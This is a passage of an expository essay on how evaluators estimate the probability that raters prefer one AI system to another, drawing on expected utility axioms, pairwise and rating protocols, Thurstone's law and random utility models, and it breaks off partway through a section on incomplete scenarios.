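# Estimating the Probability That Raters Prefer One AI System to Another

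## Background: what it means to prefer one AI system to another

People who build, buy or study AI systems often want to know which of two systems other people would prefer. One measure of this is the population preference probability, the chance that a rater picked at random from some population prefers system X to system Y. Here, a system is an AI model together with its settings, an output is one text, image or answer that the system produces for one prompt, and a rater is a person who judges outputs or systems. Researchers estimate the population preference probability by averaging the probabilities that raters give for their own preferences. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proposed this approach in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* for machine-written text, which was usually evaluated by scoring texts one at a time.

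A rater can read an entire output, but not every output a system could produce. There are far too many, and, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out, the same prompt may produce a different one each time. So we need to define carefully what it means for a rater to prefer X to Y.

### Systems as lotteries

Economists call an option with an uncertain result a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over a set of outcomes. The term is not limited to gambling. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson applies it to any option that could turn out in several ways, provided that the person choosing knows the probabilities or thinks it appropriate to act as if she did.

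Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat a text-generating system as a lottery of this kind. For a given prompt, the model and its settings fix a probability for every possible output. Prompts also have a distribution, because users ask for some things more often than others. A system is therefore a lottery over prompts in which each prize is a lottery over outputs. Economists call this a compound lottery, and multiplying the probabilities from the two stages turns it into a simple one.

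Suppose each user of a writing service sends one of two prompts. Six in ten ask for a birthday poem, and the rest ask for a letter appealing against a parking fine. System X's poems are good 90% of the time and dull otherwise, and its letters are clear 70% of the time and garbled otherwise. System Y's poems are good 60% of the time, and its letters are clear 95% of the time. The probability that a request to X results in a good poem is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and we can calculate the probabilities of the other outcomes in the same way.

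| Output | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good poem | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Dull poem | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Clear letter | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Garbled letter | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Each column adds up to 1 and, for this purpose, fully describes a system. A real system spreads its probability over an enormous number of different poems and letters, but the arithmetic is the same. Whether X is better than Y has no answer until the mix of prompts is specified, and that mix matters as much as the models do. With the mix used here, X gives a good poem or a clear letter 82% of the time and Y does so 74% of the time. If four users in ten want poems and six want letters, the figures become 78% for X and 81% for Y, although neither system has changed.

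Collapsing the two stages into one column also assumes the reduction of compound lotteries, which Stefánsson lists as an "often forgotten" axiom. Under this axiom, two lotteries that give the same final probabilities are equally good, however those probabilities arise. Imagine one system that returns a blank page for the same tenth of prompts every time, and another that returns a blank page one time in ten on any prompt. The overall chance of a blank page is the same for both, but many users would still prefer the first because they can learn which prompts to avoid. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of average success rates for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The average doesn't show whether an agent fails predictably on certain tasks or at random.

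### Utility and preference orderings

Economists compare lotteries by assigning each outcome a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is to one person. The utility of a text is how good the rater finds it, either overall or in some respect such as coherence. A rater's preference ordering is their ranking of the systems from best to worst. Raters can also rank outputs, and most of the difficulty in this subject is in deriving a ranking of systems from a ranking of outputs.

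If utility is ordinal, only the order of the numbers has meaning. If it is cardinal, the sizes of the gaps between them also have meaning, and these can determine which system has the higher average utility. For example, a rater of the writing service might assign a utility of 100 to a good poem, 80 to a clear letter, 40 to a dull poem and 0 to a garbled letter. Weighting each utility by the probability of that output gives an average of 78.8 for X and 76.0 for Y. If the dull poem's utility rises from 40 to 70, the four outputs stay in the same order, but the averages become 80.6 for X and 83.2 for Y, so Y now has the higher average. Because order alone cannot settle such comparisons, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) requires cardinal utility for comparing risky options.

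The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, suggested measuring utility with lotteries. For a dull poem, we set the garbled letter at 0 and the good poem at 100, then offer the rater a choice between the dull poem for certain and a gamble that yields the good poem with some probability and the garbled letter otherwise. The dull poem's utility is the percentage chance of the good poem at which the rater is indifferent between the two options. It is 40 for a rater who is indifferent at 40%, and 70 for one who is indifferent at 70%.

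The end points of the scale are arbitrary. Multiplying all of a rater's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the rater's preferences. A 70 from one rater therefore need not mean the same as a 70 from another, which causes problems when evaluators average over several people.

### The four axioms

A system's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outputs, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a rater will prefer the system with the higher expected utility if the rater's preferences satisfy four conditions. To picture these conditions, it helps to think of a mixture of two systems, X and Z, as a service that sends each prompt to X with a fixed probability and to Z otherwise.

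Completeness is the assumption that, for any two systems, a rater either prefers one or is indifferent, which rules out having no view. Stefánsson quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that this is perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because a person may feel unable to reach an "honest" decision about options he will never face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of an electrician who has never thought much about becoming a singer or an astronaut and may reasonably have no preference between the two. Stefánsson also cites the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who finds the axiom compelling as a norm because a choice has to be made anyway.

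Transitivity requires that a rater who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z. Few people dispute it. A person who violates it holds the first two views but prefers Z to X. If he has X, he would pay a little to trade it for Z, then accept trading Z for Y and Y for X, and end up with X again but less money.

Under continuity, if Y ranks between X and Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to the rater as Y. No system is so bad that even the smallest share of it makes the mixture worse than Y. People risk their lives slightly when they cross a busy road to pick up a ten-dollar note, which suggests that continuity can hold even when the bad outcome is death, where it sounds too strong.

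Independence requires that a rater who prefers X to Y still prefers the mixture containing X when both are mixed with the same share of a third system, Z. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky doubt that this holds for text systems. Suppose X and Y never produce offensive text but Z sometimes does. A company with a public chatbot might prefer X to Y but find both mixtures unusable, and so be indifferent between them.

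People also violate independence when the prizes are sums of money, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. In a version with a hundred tickets, many people choose a certain $2,400 over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. Independence rules out this switch, because both options changed in the same way. Researchers still disagree about whether the switch is a mistake.

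What the axioms buy is considerable. A rater's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u over outputs such that

X is at least as good as Y ⇔ E[u(output of X)] ≥ E[u(output of Y)],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. An evaluator could then have the rater score a sample of outputs from each system, average the scores, and read off a preference between two systems that the rater has never seen whole. If the rater's preferences break one of the axioms, the evaluator can still calculate the averages, but the higher average need not belong to the system that the rater prefers.

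### The two usual protocols

The first common method is rating. Raters score each output, the evaluator averages the scores for each system, and the system with the higher average wins. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call this outcome-level absolute assessment. The scale is often a Likert scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, and sometimes a continuous scale from 0 to 100.

Machine translation researchers have tried several ways of rating translations. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which draws on ten years of ratings from the field's annual competition, describes three. In the first, raters, mostly non-experts, give each translation a score from 0 to 100. In the second, professional translators mark errors, and each minor error generally counts for 1 penalty point and each major error for 5. The third is a hybrid in which experts mark the errors and then give a score from 0 to 100.

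In the second method, a rater sees one output from X and one from Y, usually for the same prompt, and picks the better one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call this outcome-level relative assessment. Counting the picks gives the output-level win rate, which is how often a single output of X beats a single output of Y. Evaluators often then fit a statistical model, such as the Bradley–Terry model, that turns the picks into a score for each system.

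In 2022, paired comparisons were reportedly uncommon, and ratings made up the great majority of human evaluations. But *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* reports that researchers have increasingly taken up paired comparison. One public dataset from the website LMArena, used in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), holds 140,000 human votes on more than 1,200 pairs of models.

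The appeal of asking raters to choose between systems is mostly practical. Choosing is simpler than scoring, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that raters often agree with one another more when they choose. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) adds that raters comparing long texts don't need to learn precise definitions of each criterion, and that direct comparison can reveal small differences that separate scores miss.

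Both methods collect judgments about outputs, and each needs a way to infer preferences between systems from them. For ratings, the theorem justifies this inference if the scores behave as cardinal utilities and the rater's preferences satisfy the four axioms. Averaging over several raters also requires their scales to match. Papers that report average ratings seldom mention these assumptions, and a plain average appears to require none.

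The assumptions of paired voting are explicit in the statistical model that turns votes into scores. That model rests on a simpler assumption, that a rater prefers the system whose outputs win more often. A vote records which output won but not by how much, so a narrow win counts as much as a disastrous loss.

### Typical output and worst output

Two raters, Ana and Ben, judge two systems, X and Y, on the same ten prompts, scoring each output from 0 to 100. Both give X's output 80 on nine of the prompts and 5 on the tenth, where X produces nonsense. They give every output of Y 60. X has the higher average, 72.5 against 60, and scores higher than Y on nine of the ten prompts.

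Ana reads each output before she uses it and can throw away occasional nonsense, so she judges a system by its typical output and prefers X. Ben judges by the worst output, because he sends outputs straight to customers, and he prefers Y. Their scores are identical, and their votes would be too, so any rule that uses only scores or votes must infer the same preference for both and will be wrong about one of them.

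Strictly speaking, Ben breaks the continuity axiom. To someone who looks only at the worst case, a mixture with any chance of a 5 is as bad as a certain 5, so no mixture of 5s and 80s is exactly as good as a 60. A defender of expected utility could reply that Ben's scores are not his utilities. If the nonsense is worth −200 to him, X averages 52 and Y still averages 60, so his choice obeys the axioms. Stefánsson reports that critics answer that two people may value every outcome alike and still differ over a gamble, because one of them minds risk more. The dispute hardly matters to an evaluator, because Ben's form shows the same 80s, 60s and 5 as Ana's whichever side is right.

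Differences of this kind show up among the strongest current systems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants of a question right on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers. The same five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on this measure of consistency, a spread of about twelve points compared with two on single tries. The researchers graded answers as right or wrong and did not collect preferences, but a rater in Ben's position would have good reason to look at the consistency figures.

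Some evaluators have chosen measures that fit Ben's preference. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) compares models by the whole distribution of their scores, using a test chosen for its sensitivity to low scores. Either choice represents some raters well but misrepresents others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concluded that there is no canonical way to turn a rater's judgments of outputs into that rater's preference between systems.

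This difficulty does not arise with most lotteries, because one can ask people which they prefer. An investor can say what split of stocks and bonds she wants without first scoring every possible return. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky granted that raters who have read a handful of texts cannot say definitively which of two systems they prefer. They asked whether an evaluator could instead question raters about the systems directly and let them answer with a probability.

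## The formula: averaging over raters' preferences

Suppose an evaluator puts this question to Ana and Ben. Ana might say there is a 90% chance that she prefers X, while Ben, who worries about the nonsense, might say 20%. If these two made up the whole population, the population preference probability would be their average, 55%. For a population of any size, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the formula

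P[X ≻ Y] = ∫ P[X ≻ᵢ Y] p(≻ᵢ) d≻ᵢ.

The symbol ≻ stands for strict preference. With the subscript i it refers to one rater's preference, and without a subscript it refers to the population's. P[X ≻ᵢ Y] is rater i's individual preference probability, which usually lies strictly between 0 and 1 because the rater has seen only some of what each system can produce. p(≻ᵢ) is the frequency of that rater's preferences in the population. The integral sign and d≻ᵢ mean that we multiply each individual probability by its frequency and add up the products over the population. Since the frequencies add up to 1, the result is a weighted average.

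The notation is a little loose. If ≻ᵢ is literally a ranking, it either places X above Y or does not, so the probability of X ≻ᵢ Y could only be 0 or 1. The formula makes more sense if i stands for a rater with a certain amount of knowledge about the systems. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky read it this way, and they count a rater who later reads more outputs as a new agent.

If we group raters by their answers, we can write the integral as a plain sum:

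P[X ≻ Y] = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ.

Here q₁ is the individual preference probability of everyone in group 1, w₁ is that group's share of the population, and so on for the other groups. Suppose half of the raters put their chance of preferring X at 0.9, another 30% put it at 0.4, and the remaining 20% put it at 0.2. Then

P[X ≻ Y] = (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.61.

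If each of the n raters forms a separate group, each has a weight of 1/n and the sum is an ordinary average, as it was for Ana and Ben. If the raters do not resemble the population of interest, the evaluator can use unequal weights instead.

The probability that the population prefers Y is 0.39, because Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that each rater's chances of preferring X and of preferring Y add up to 1. They call a rater at exactly 0.5 indifferent, and do the same for a population at 0.5. This can be misleading for populations, because if half of the raters are certain that they prefer X and half are certain that they prefer Y, the average is 0.5 but no rater is indifferent.

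### Disagreement between raters and doubt within a rater

Suppose we draw a rater at random, and then draw that rater's verdict, X or Y, using the rater's own probability. In the example above, the verdict is X 61% of the time. The verdict varies both because raters differ and because each rater is unsure, so it could change even if we drew the same person twice.

We can measure the two separately. Count a verdict for X as 1 and a verdict for Y as 0, and write P for the population preference probability and q for an individual one. The variance of the verdict is P(1 − P), and it splits into two parts:

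P(1 − P) = average of (q − P)² + average of q(1 − q).

The average of (q − P)² measures disagreement between raters and is zero if they all give the same probability. The average of q(1 − q) measures raters' own uncertainty and is zero if they are all certain. Here are both quantities for three populations with the same P.

| Population | P[X ≻ Y] | Disagreement between raters | Doubt within raters |
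|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: 50% at 0.9, 30% at 0.4, 20% at 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.089 | 0.149 |
| Undecided: everyone at 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.238 |
| Split: 61% at 1, 39% at 0 | 0.61 | 0.238 | 0 |

An evaluator who knows only the average cannot tell which of these populations it came from, and the best next step may differ between them. In the undecided population, it may be worth showing raters more outputs, since they could all come to prefer the same system. In the split population, more outputs would not change anyone's preference. A company that launched only X there would give 39% of its users a system they are sure they like less, so it would be better to offer both.

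In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a version of this problem for single outputs. Their models give a user several answers to a prompt, and the user picks one. They show that training a model for the best single-answer win rate can make it produce the majority's favourite every time, so the extra answers are redundant. If 61% of users prefer one answer and 39% prefer another, such a model satisfies only 61% of them however many answers it gives, while giving one of each would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng prove that a suitably trained model with k answers can achieve a win rate of at least k/(k + 1) against any model that gives one answer, which is at least 75% for three answers.

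The same probabilities can also seem reasonable across a group but strange within one person. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a politician who randomly acts as an unflinching republican half the time and as an astute socialist the other half. Most people would not call this politician rational, but they would find nothing odd about two politicians who each held one of these positions. Similarly, a rater who has read five outputs can sensibly give a probability of 0.5, but we would want an explanation if a rater knew both systems thoroughly and still picked a different one each day.

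A single rater's doubt can have more than one cause. In the 1950s the economist Jacob Marschak studied people who choose one option on some occasions and another on others. Lenfant (2018) reports in *Probabilising the consumer*, a history of this research, that Marschak could not tell from the choices alone whether such a person knew too little to compare the options fully or found them equally desirable. The difference matters for prediction because someone who lacks information may later get it.

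### When the average and the majority disagree

The population preference probability is the average of raters' individual probabilities of preferring X, so it can favour Y even when most raters lean towards X. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X with probability 0.55 and 40% prefer X with probability 0.10. The average is 0.33 + 0.04 = 0.37, so Y wins. Majority rule would choose X, because it rounds 0.55 up to a full vote for X and 0.10 down to a full vote for Y.

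Each rater's effect on the average depends on their distance from 0.5. The raters who lean towards X are only 0.05 above it, and together they raise the average by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The others are 0.40 below it and lower the average by 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16. The average can favour Y even when a very large majority leans towards X. If 90% of raters are at 0.55 and the other 10% are certain that they prefer Y, the average is 0.495. The average and the majority always favour the same system if all raters are equally sure of their preference.

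The best argument for giving confident raters more influence is that an individual preference probability is a forecast of the rater's own preference. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters put their probability of preferring X at 0.55, and the other 40 put it at 0.10. If these forecasts are accurate and all the raters go on to read enough outputs to become certain, 33 of the first group and 4 of the second will prefer X. That makes 37 raters for X and 63 for Y, which matches the average probability of 0.37. Counting the raters who leaned towards X would have predicted 60.

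The average is also less sensitive than majority rule to small changes in a rater's preference. If a rater's preference for X rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the average hardly changes, but under majority rule the rater's whole vote switches from Y to X.

One objection is that confidence is not the same as strength of preference. A rater can be 99% sure that she prefers X but hardly care which system she gets, while another who is only 60% sure may have a lot to lose from the wrong choice. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their method does not measure the size of a preference, and that a new system may not be worth deploying if people are certain they prefer it but only slightly. Majority rule also ignores the size of preferences, but it does not give more influence to raters who are more certain.

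Raters may also be overconfident. In one of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's experiments, raters who had seen only one image from each system were surprisingly certain about which system was better. In the example where Y won with an average of 0.37, suppose the raters who said 0.10 should have said 0.45. The average would then be 0.51, and X would win.

Raters who want a particular result can also exaggerate. In the mixed population, which averaged 0.61, half of the raters lean towards Y. If they all report 0, the average falls to 0.45 and Y wins. If those who lean towards X respond by reporting 1, the average is 0.50. When everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the average is the share of raters who lean towards X, so averaging becomes a vote count.

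An evaluator who distrusts raters' answers because of possible overconfidence or exaggeration should also look at the share of raters leaning each way. But these concerns don't justify preferring majority rule when the answers are good. If the aim is to estimate how many people would prefer X, a rater who is almost evenly torn should count as about half a supporter of each system.

### Thurstone and variable judgments

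Psychologists worked with probabilities of this kind about a century ago. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that people who judge the same two things repeatedly do not always give the same answer. His examples included lifted weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. He supposed that how good a sample of handwriting seems to an observer varies a little from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever of two samples seems better at that moment.

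Thurstone defined his scale of perceived quality so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The proportion of judgments that one sample wins then gives its distance from the other on the scale. In the simplest version, the samples fluctuate equally and independently, and

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂,

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples, and x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve that has the winning proportion below it. For a sample that wins 61% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.28, so the samples are about 0.4 apart. The unit is the standard deviation of one sample's fluctuations.

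This law applied to a single observer who compares each pair many times, so the 61% measured one person's doubt. Thurstone then extended it to groups in which each observer compares each pair once, where the 61% reflects both doubt within each person and disagreement between people. He considered this safe for practical purposes as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". The split population in the table above is such a group. Its members' impressions of quality would cluster around two different values, and a distance of 0.4 would not describe what any of them perceived.

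Economists were slower to take up the idea. According to Lenfant, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen proposed in 1936 that a consumer who hesitates between two options has a probability of choosing each one when the choice comes up several times, but other economists almost never mentioned this work before 1950. In 1958, Georgescu-Roegen set out axioms for these probabilities. One was that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over A add up to 1, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also assume. He called a probability of one half "complete indifference" and any probability other than 0 or 1 "indifference", so every rater in the mixed population is indifferent in his sense.

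### Block and Marschak's random rankings

In 1960 H. D. Block and Marschak described choice as a draw from a probability distribution over rankings. As Rubinstein and Segal explain in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (2012), a person has a set of rankings in mind, each with its own probability. Whenever two options come up, the person draws a ranking at random using these probabilities and picks the option ranked higher.

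Block and Marschak's work gave economists the random utility model, in which the utility of each option varies and a person chooses whichever option has the highest utility at the time. Block and Marschak did not need Thurstone's bell curve. As *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* explains, the original model did not specify how the utilities were distributed, and researchers later added particular distributions to make it usable in practice.

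Economists also apply the model to whole populations. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011), p(≻) is the fraction of consumers who have a given ranking ≻. J options have J! = J × (J − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings, so three systems can be ranked in six ways. The shares in this table are invented.

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of raters | X above Y? |
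|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.25 | Yes |
| X, Z, Y | 0.20 | Yes |
| Z, X, Y | 0.16 | Yes |
| Y, X, Z | 0.15 | No |
| Y, Z, X | 0.14 | No |
| Z, Y, X | 0.10 | No |

To find the population preference probability, we add up the shares of the rankings that have X above Y:

P[X ≻ Y] = Σ p(≻) × 1{X ≻ Y} = 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.61.

The sum runs over all six rankings, and 1{X ≻ Y} equals 1 for a ranking with X above Y and 0 otherwise. Sher and colleagues' equation also covers choices from larger sets. When all three systems are available, the probability that a rater picks X is the combined share of the rankings with X first, which is 0.45.

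This is the special case of the 2022 formula in which every rater is certain. P[X ≻ᵢ Y] is then 1 for a rater who ranks X above Y and 0 for one who ranks Y above X, so it equals 1{X ≻ Y}, and the integral over preferences becomes a sum over rankings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do not cite Block and Marschak, but they point out that if preferences were complete, individual probabilities could only be 0 or 1.

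With two systems, we can also rewrite a rater's doubt as a mixture of definite rankings. A rater who prefers X with probability 0.9 contributes as much to the average as ten raters with a tenth of the weight each, nine who certainly prefer X and one who certainly prefers Y. With three or more systems, this works only if the probabilities for the different pairs satisfy certain consistency conditions.

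The shares in such a table can describe a group or an individual. In Sher and colleagues' work, they are fractions of consumers. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, use the same sum for a single human, animal or language model, where each share is the probability that the individual has a given ranking when choosing. They asked 20 language models to choose between gambles and read the probability of each choice directly from the model's output probabilities. With people, researchers have to estimate these probabilities from repeated trials.

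Rubinstein and Segal's calculations show why it matters whether the rankings belong to one person or to many. If the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY (best first) each have a probability of one third, they could each belong to a third of the raters, and every rater would be consistent. They could also belong to one rater who draws a new ranking for every comparison. That rater has a one in three chance of having circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, or the reverse), which Rubinstein and Segal prove is the highest chance that any distribution over the rankings can produce. The probability of preferring X to Y is two thirds in both cases, so an evaluator who had only that number could not tell the two cases apart.

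Sher and colleagues show that with four or more options, even knowing the share of people who choose each option from every possible set is generally not enough to work out the share who have each ranking. Counting makes this plausible. Four options have 24 rankings, whose shares add up to 1, so there are 23 numbers to find. The choice data supply only 17 independent numbers, with one from each of the six pairs, two from each of the four sets of three, and three from the full set. Pairwise votes alone supply only six, and Sprumont (2025) likewise notes that pairwise fractions are less informative than a full distribution of preferences.

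As one remedy, Sher and colleagues propose following the same people through several choices, so that the data show who chose what. Asking each rater for a probability has a similar advantage, even when there are only two systems. Earlier researchers typically inferred the probability from definite choices, but an evaluator who asks for it and keeps the individual answers can see whether an average of 0.61 came from undecided raters or from raters who disagree with each other.

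## Why a rater who has seen a few outputs has no fixed preference

The formula differs from a vote count only if some individual preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that nearly all of them do.

### The argument from partial exposure

Raters almost never see everything a system can produce, so they cannot be absolutely certain which system they prefer. Complete preferences, which would make each individual preference probability either 0 or 1, are therefore unrealistic. On this argument, an evaluator should treat preferences as stochastic, describing each one by a probability instead of a fixed verdict.

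The opening premise leaves out indifference, which completeness also allows and which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky represent as 0.5. The omission is minor because exact indifference is probably rare, but it leaves the meaning of 0.5 unclear. It could mean that a rater has read thousands of outputs and finds the systems equally good, or that the rater has read nothing. In the 2022 story experiment, raters were instructed to put down 50% if they had "absolutely no idea which is better".

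These two raters respond differently to a small improvement in X, such as a fix to a minor formatting fault. The rater who found the systems exactly equal now prefers X, so her probability of preferring it rises from 0.5 to 1. The rater who has read nothing still has almost no idea which system he would prefer, so his probability barely changes.

A rater who has seen only a sample of outputs can still be practically certain which system they prefer. For example, someone who reads twenty outputs from each system and finds that all of Y's are gibberish does not need to read the rest. The number of outputs a rater needs also depends on how they judge systems. Ben, who judges by the worst output, needs more than Ana, who judges by the typical one. If X produces nonsense on a tenth of prompts, a sample of five outputs will contain no nonsense 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Ben would have to read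 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing any nonsense.

The weakest step is the last one, which infers from a rater's uncertainty that her preferences are incomplete. A rater who has seen only a few of X's outputs could have a complete ranking of every possible system and still not know which of those systems X is. Her answer would then lie between 0 and 1 even though her preferences were complete.

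The rater may even have a definite preference now. If she had to use one of the two systems tomorrow, she could choose X based on five outputs and have no doubt that it was the better choice given what she had seen. Standard decision theory treats such a choice, like an investor's choice of shares, as a definite preference between uncertain options. A rater who answers 70% may therefore have a settled preference for X given what she knows, and a 70% chance of preferring X if she knew both systems well. The probability in the 2022 formula makes sense only as a description of this better-informed preference.

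### Not knowing a preference and not having one

Economists who study incomplete preferences usually have in mind a person who may understand both options and still be unable to rank them. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give the example of a patient choosing between two medical treatments. One is expected to add 20 years of life at 70% quality, and the other 15 years at 90% quality. The patient can know all this and still have no clear preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem assumes complete preferences, conceded that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for such people.

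Karni and Vierø also define indifference in a way that separates it from this condition. A person is indifferent between X and Y if the options she prefers to X are exactly those she prefers to Y. An indifferent person must therefore prefer an improved version of X to Y. If she cannot rank the improved version against Y, she is not indifferent, and X and Y are noncomparable for her.

Noncomparability can come from imprecise beliefs or imprecise tastes. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes a standard model of each. In Truman Bewley's model, a person considers a set of probability distributions possible and ranks X above Y only if X has the higher expected utility under every one of them. In Aumann's model, the person knows the probabilities but has a set of utility functions, and ranks X above Y only if every function gives X the higher expected utility.

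Ben's choice illustrates both models. X is worth 80 to him when it works, and Y is always worth 60. Suppose he is sure that nonsense is worth −200, but thinks its share of X's outputs could be anything from 2% to 20%. X's expected utility is then somewhere between 24 and 74.4, so he cannot rank X against Y. If reading more outputs narrowed the range to between 8% and 12%, X's expected utility would be between 46.4 and 57.6, and he would prefer Y.

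Now suppose Ben knows that exactly 10% of X's outputs are nonsense but cannot decide how much that matters to him. If nonsense could be worth anything from −200 to 5, X's expected utility lies between 52 and 72.5, and he again has no fixed preference. Seeing more outputs would not help this time, because he already knows what X produces.

Nielsen and Rigotti looked for gaps of this kind in an online experiment with more than 1,300 people. Participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could report that they were unable to rank two gambles, and could separately report indifference. In the main sample, 39% said at least once that they could not rank a pair, but in only about 3% of comparisons. Imprecise beliefs did not explain most of these answers. Among participants who were sure of their estimate of the chance of a verb,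 36% reported being unable to rank a pair, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. The proportion did not change when the experimenters told people the probability. Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that people were mainly unsure of their attitude to risk, which information about the gambles would not settle.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, removed the role of taste by having people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Everyone prefers to win, so only beliefs about the shapes could be imprecise. Many choices fitted ordinary expected utility theory. Those that did not were often inconsistent even with a very general class of complete preferences, so imprecise beliefs also seem to leave some people unable to rank options. Halevy and colleagues criticise the word-of-the-day experiment because its payments did not guarantee that honest answers earned the most.

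These experiments used money gambles. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, 76% of participants reported at least one pair that they could not rank. Two systems that write stories are surely harder to compare than two gambles with two prizes each, so the low figure of 3% does not show that evaluators can ignore the problem.

Raters' preferences may therefore be incomplete, although for a different reason from the one Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give. A single probability does not fix this, because it cannot separately record the chance that a rater would be unable to rank the systems. Consider a rater who thinks that, if she knew both systems well, she would have a 50% chance of preferring X, a 20% chance of preferring Y and a 30% chance of being unable to rank them. As her probability of preferring X, she might reasonably write 50%, 65% if she splits the 30% evenly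 between the systems, or 71% if she excludes it and rescales the rest. An evaluator could let her tick a box for "cannot compare". Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, proposes letting people with ambiguous beliefs answer with a range, such as 30 to 70 percent.

The cause of a rater's doubt is harder to tell from choices alone, as Marschak found. Someone who picks X one day and Y another may also want to try something else. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) offers methods for identifying when such choices fit indifference, indecision or experimentation.

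### A new agent after every output

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky count a rater who reads more outputs as a new agent, so an agent in their formula is a person at a particular level of exposure. In their example, someone starts at 0.5 before reading anything, moves to 0.7 after some reading, and eventually reaches 1. They count these as three agents, so no single agent's preference has changed.

This makes the formula consistent but changes what "population" means. Ninety people who have each read five outputs from each system are a sample from the population of people with an exposure of five. If they all read three more, they become a sample from a different population, and the two estimates can differ without either being wrong. Sometimes the low-exposure population is the relevant one, such as when a company wants to know which of two systems people will subscribe to after trying each on five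 prompts.

Strictly speaking, to keep each agent's beliefs fixed, we would have to define the agent by the particular outputs she had seen, not just by her level of exposure. A person who happened to read five of X's best outputs would form different beliefs than if she had read five of its worst.

A more serious difficulty is that if we define raters by their current beliefs, they cannot learn anything or turn out to be wrong. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suspect that the over-confident raters in their image experiment failed to imagine how much one system's images vary. This criticism makes sense only if the raters were confident in a belief that more images could have shown to be false. The obvious candidate is a belief about which system those same people would prefer after seeing many more images.

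The case for averaging already treated a rater's answer as a forecast of that later preference. In Bayesian terms, the rater starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over how good the two systems might be, and revises it after each output by the rules of probability. Her answer is then

q = P(she would prefer X after full exposure, given the outputs she has seen so far).

This reading is compatible with complete preferences, and it explains why answers tend to move towards 0 or 1 as raters read more. It also means that raters' answers can be wrong. When raters answer 70%, they should turn out to prefer X about 70% of the time. Raters who meet this standard at every probability are well calibrated.

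One problem with the Bayesian reading is that nobody ever has full exposure to a system. Reading thousands of outputs might also change a person's taste instead of revealing it, since a style that charms a reader for twenty poems may be tiresome after two hundred. And a rater who still couldn't rank the systems after full exposure would have no preference to forecast. The new-agent definition avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on later preferences. But most evaluators want to know which system people would favour once they knew both, so interpreting the probability as a forecast is more useful to them.

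### Incomplete scenarios

Economists ran into the same problem when they asked people about choices they had not yet made. Manski (1999), in *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios*, studied survey questions that give people only part of the information they would have when actually choosing. He pointed out that people's answers depend on both their preferences and their expectations about whatever the question leaves out.

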